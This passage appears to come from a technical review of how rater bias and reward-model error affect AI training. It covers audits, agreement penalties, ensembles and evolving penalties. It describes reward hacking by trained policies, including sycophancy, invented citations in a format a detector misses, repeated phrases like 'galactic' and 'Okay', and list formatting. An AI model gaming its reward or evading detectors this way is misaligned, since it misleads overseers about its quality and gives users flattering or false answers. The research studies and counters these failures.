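A standard error shows how far an average might move with a new sample of raters. The usual formula for it is right only if the raters' errors are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200. Ratings within a group correlate at 0.1, perhaps because its members share a schedule and see the same distressing material. The 1,000 raters then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones, so a standard error that ignored the grouping would be too small by a factor of 4.6.

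Correcting the standard error doesn't remove a shift that the groups have in common. Suppose, as in another of their illustrations, that a fifth of the ratings come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose a certain kind of answer. Such answers then win 53% of comparisons instead of 50%, so an estimate of how often people prefer them is off by 3 percentage points. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives them a reward 0.12 higher, and training at $\beta = 5$ would multiply their odds by 1.8.

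Developers often vet AI judges by correlating their scores with reference labels. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested one judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. The overall correlation was 0.47, but picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have over a random pick. Some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge whose scores reflect this will have a good overall correlation. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. The judge's coarse scale also produced ties in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

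### Survey methods applied to AI ratings

Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for signs of this in two datasets of AI ratings by finding people who had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version of it 0. For three pairs of prompts that were equivalent in meaning, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points.

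These inconsistencies did not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the dataset with the reactor prompts, the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but the filtered labels aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity could come from the scale itself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" can apply that reading consistently and pass every consistency check. Such raters are more dangerous under optimization than erratic ones because a policy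 can learn what they reward.

Rewording is the more useful of the two kinds of repetition for testing a target. Raters who react differently to wording mostly add noise, but if most of them prefer the same wording, a policy can raise its reward through wording alone. A developer should therefore check whether rewording shifts most raters' scores in the same direction.

Harvey and colleagues want annotation teams to find out why labels go wrong before trying to fix them. For example, a rater may have ignored the instructions, or the instructions may never have defined "helpful", and retraining the rater helps only in the first case. Of the validity checks they list, discriminant validity comes closest to what an optimization target requires. It means that labels should not correlate with things they aren't supposed to measure, such as an answer's length. None of the ten people they interviewed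 about annotation projects reported checking it.

Ratings could pass this check too and still do damage. In the example above, flattery accounts for only 3% of the variance in a single rater's scores, which most researchers would consider negligible. Some interviewees instead considered labels valid if a model could learn to predict them. Labels with a shared bias do well on that test, because a habit that all the raters have is easy to predict.

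To detect the effects of raters' changing states, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that an auditor with access to rater records check whether preferences drift during a work session, or shift in many raters at once after a change in their conditions. An outsider could instead compare models' answers to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral. If strained raters reward immediate and unconditional validation, such validation should be most common in answers to the distressing prompts.

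The outsider's version examines what a model writes after training, so it could detect a bias that training had amplified, but it couldn't trace the bias to working conditions. The version based on rater records would miss any preference that raters always have, as they may for flattery. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also warn against relying on a reward model's accuracy on held-out ratings, because held-out ratings from the same raters contain the same shift.

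### Tests that fit a target

A test of a training target has to examine the kinds of outputs that training will favor. It also needs a source of judgment that doesn't share the raters' errors. Ferrara and colleagues showed this for human votes, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores from a panel of AI judges alone can reveal an error that all the judges make.

Developers can measure the reward tilt with little effort before training starts. They take a few hundred answers, make a second version of each that differs only in one trait, such as an added compliment, and score both with the reward model. If the differences in score have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 225 pairs give a standard error of 0.1, which is small enough to detect a tilt of 0.2. Training at $\beta = 5$ would turn a tilt of that size into a 2.7-fold increase in the odds of a compliment. Comparing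 the highest scores as well as the averages, as Shapira and colleagues did, is also useful because strong optimization depends on the top of the distribution.

This test can only find traits that someone thinks to check for. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. Few developers would check for that word. To find patterns like this, developers have to read the trained policy's outputs.

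They can also ask raters to judge the trained policy's outputs afresh. If all the scores are on a common scale, the error on those outputs splits into two parts:

$$\text{score} - \text{true value} = (\text{score} - \text{new ratings}) + (\text{new ratings} - \text{true value}).$$

The gap between the score and the new ratings is the reward model's error. With enough new ratings to average out random error, the gap between those ratings and true value is the raters' shared bias. Suppose training raises the score by 3 points and the new ratings by 2, but a careful audit finds an improvement of only half a point. The reward model then accounts for 1 point of the overstatement, and the raters account for the other 1.5. Collecting more comparisons of these outputs could correct the reward model's error but would reproduce the raters' bias.

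The audit has to use people who can catch what the raters miss. For questions of fact, extra time and resources may be enough, as they were when Hosking and colleagues rechecked the crowdworkers' verdicts. Another round of quick approval judgments, like the A/B test before the GPT-4o update, is not enough.

Experts don't always share a standard, though. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 AI answers to mental health prompts. The intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement) ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities rated, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized culture. Three people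 are too few to show how common each approach is. But an average of their ratings would match none of these approaches, so a developer would have to choose a standard before an audit could measure anything.

Audits also contain random error, which can look like shared bias. If an auditor happens to score an answer too low, every judge appears to have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab show that a second, independent audit solves this problem. If a judge's error is $e$ and the auditors' errors are $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, the judge's apparent errors are $e - \eta_1$ and $e - \eta_2$, and

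$$\mathrm{Cov}(e - \eta_1,\; e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(e),$$

provided that the three errors are unrelated. Finding suitable auditors among AI models is difficult. Afrin and Shihab tried two from different model families, and their rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

The most informative test is to measure true value at several levels of optimization pressure. For best-of-N, a developer could draw 1,000 answers to each of 200 prompts and find the highest-scoring answer among the first 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Auditors would judge these 800 answers without knowing which group each came from. If the audited quality is still rising at 1,000, the score is a reasonable target up to that point, and if it peaks at 100, the developer knows to stop there. Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-N does, so it needs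 a separate test on versions of the policy saved during training.

The evaluator used to plot such a curve should not have been trained on the same ratings as the reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) judged the same policies with two AI evaluators. One was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and the other was a general language model that had not been trained on them. The general model detected a larger decline under strong optimization.

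A small audit can find a common problem but can't rule out a rare one. Afrin and Shihab tried to prove a limit on how far a panel of AI judges could overrate answers to mathematics problems, but 80 pairs of answers were too few to give a useful limit. They estimate that they would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Calibration factors and KL limits

When a test reveals a shared bias, applying the economists' constant calibration factor doesn't help, because it leaves the answers in the same order. A correction that shrinks high scores more than low ones also leaves the best-of-N choice unchanged if it preserves that order. A correction can remove the bias only if it lowers the scores of some answers relative to others for the same prompt.

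A limit on KL divergence also leaves the ranking unchanged. It constrains how far the policy can move, which preserves real gains if the limit is close to where true value peaks, but it restricts improvements in quality as well as the growth of the bias. Without audits showing how quality changes as KL divergence increases, a developer has little basis for choosing the limit.

### The agreement penalty

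Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that changes the ranking. Their training reward is $r - \lambda A$, where $A(x,y)$ is 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 otherwise. They look for the smallest change to the trained policy that stops agreement from increasing.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the base policy's answers agree with the user. As before, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over those answers and $m_0$ is its average over the rest. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so after training their share is

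$$\frac{p\,m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda}}{p\,m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

This equals $p$ exactly when $m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$, which gives

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is smaller than $m_0$, training already reduces agreement and no penalty is necessary.

This is the smallest change as measured by the KL divergence between the corrected policy and the one that training would produce without a penalty. That divergence depends on how often each policy agrees with the user, and on how each divides its probability among the agreeing answers and among the others. The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so those divisions stay unchanged and add nothing to the divergence. Within each group, better answers keep their full advantage over worse ones.

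Under weak pressure, the right penalty $\lambda$ is approximately the reward tilt. It usually varies with pressure, though it is exactly 1 at any pressure in the example where raters gave invented citations an extra point and the answers were otherwise equally good. In the earlier case where every sycophantic answer scored 1 and one correction in a hundred scored 5, $\lambda$ is 0.79 at $\beta = 0.5$, 0.09 at $\beta = 1$ and zero soon after. A developer who kept the penalty at 0.79 as pressure increased would overcorrect.

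The penalty keeps agreement at the base policy's level, so it doesn't remove sycophancy that existed before training. Calculating it separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and Shapira and colleagues suggest one average penalty for all prompts with a false belief. They have not tried it in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N less sycophantic.

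The detector that supplies $A$ is a larger worry, because its verdict becomes part of the objective the policy is optimized for. Suppose a detector catches 95% of invented citations but always misses those in one unusual format. With a penalty of 1, the citations it catches bring no advantage, but the ones it misses still get the full extra point. At $\beta = 5$, the share of answers with an invented citation rises from 10% to 48%, and about nine in ten of those citations are in the format the detector misses. The share of answers in which the detector catches an invented citation falls from 9.5% to 5.5%, so a developer who trusted it would think the problem was shrinking.

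Random mistakes would do much less harm. If the detector missed a different 5% each time, every invented citation would have an average advantage of 0.05 points, and the share would rise only to 12.5%.

### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble replaces one reward model with the average of several. Suppose that each model's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all the models share and an independent part $u$ of its own. For $J$ models, Afrin and Shihab show that

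$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the variance among the models' scores for the same answer. Adding models reduces only the individual errors, and disagreement measures only those errors as well. If every model overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores match.

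In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four AI judges made such similar errors that they were worth about 1.5 independent judges. If further judges made equally similar errors, an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8. Averaging the judges' scores still helped somewhat. On mathematics problems, averaging five judges' scores led to a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, and overstated quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

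Ensembles work better when their members are less alike. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models that shared the same pretraining (the initial training on general text) with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. All the models then learned from the same human comparisons. In a summarization task, summaries chosen by best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the base policy's 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for those with separate pretraining.

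Even an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models can miss some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against such an ensemble, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers were lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers. Checking whether raters preferred lists would therefore have found nothing. The reward models seem to have made the same error on answers unlike those in the data, and penalizing disagreement doesn't help when they all agree. Ensembles also failed to stop models trained for summary quality from doubling the length of their summaries. Models trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

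### Retraining and evolving penalties

Once developers know which habits a reward model wrongly favors, they can retrain it to reject them. Baldo and colleagues tested this with a policy that plays the counselor in mental health conversations. They had trained their reward model on about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' judgments. They listed the habits the policy had exploited, such as opening with "Okay" or asking several questions at once. They then built about 15,000 new pairs, labeling a high-scoring reply with none of the habits as better than a reply with at least one.

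The retrained reward model picked the right answer in 78.6% of test comparisons, compared with 78.5% before retraining. Training a policy against it produced the same pattern as the first time, with the reward rising throughout while scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. Most of the habits the researchers found this time were not on the original list.

Retraining apparently closed off the known exploits but left the policy to find others. This was only one round, and the new pairs covered habits that someone had already noticed. Wolf and colleagues had more success over four rounds, but they labeled their new data with a gold reward that was correct by definition. Human raters would bring their shared bias to every round.

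Baldo and colleagues' own method leaves the reward model unchanged and updates a list of penalties while the policy trains. An AI judge checks every answer against the current list, and each penalized habit it finds takes half a point off the reward model's score. Every five steps, a larger language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one penalty to the list. A penalty lapses when the answers no longer trigger it.

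| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Score at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the penalties raised the best score and cut the later decline by about 60%, although the final policies scored lower on the reward model. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% without penalties, and it grew just as fast with them until a penalty for that opening was added. The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the counseling benchmark, which could have favored the method, but the difference at the end of training was even larger with another grader (3.54 without penalties and 4.06 with them). Reward hacking also occurred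 without penalties when the policy was trained on longer exchanges with a simulated patient, and the method worked there too.

A policy can learn to evade the judge that applies these penalties, just as it can learn to evade an agreement detector. Because the list of penalties changes, new habits may be noticed and penalized too. But the method can penalize a habit only after it appears in several of the answers under review, so it is best suited to repeated phrases and formats. A convincing falsehood that took a different form in every answer would leave no such pattern, and the model that writes the penalties might also fail to recognize it as false.
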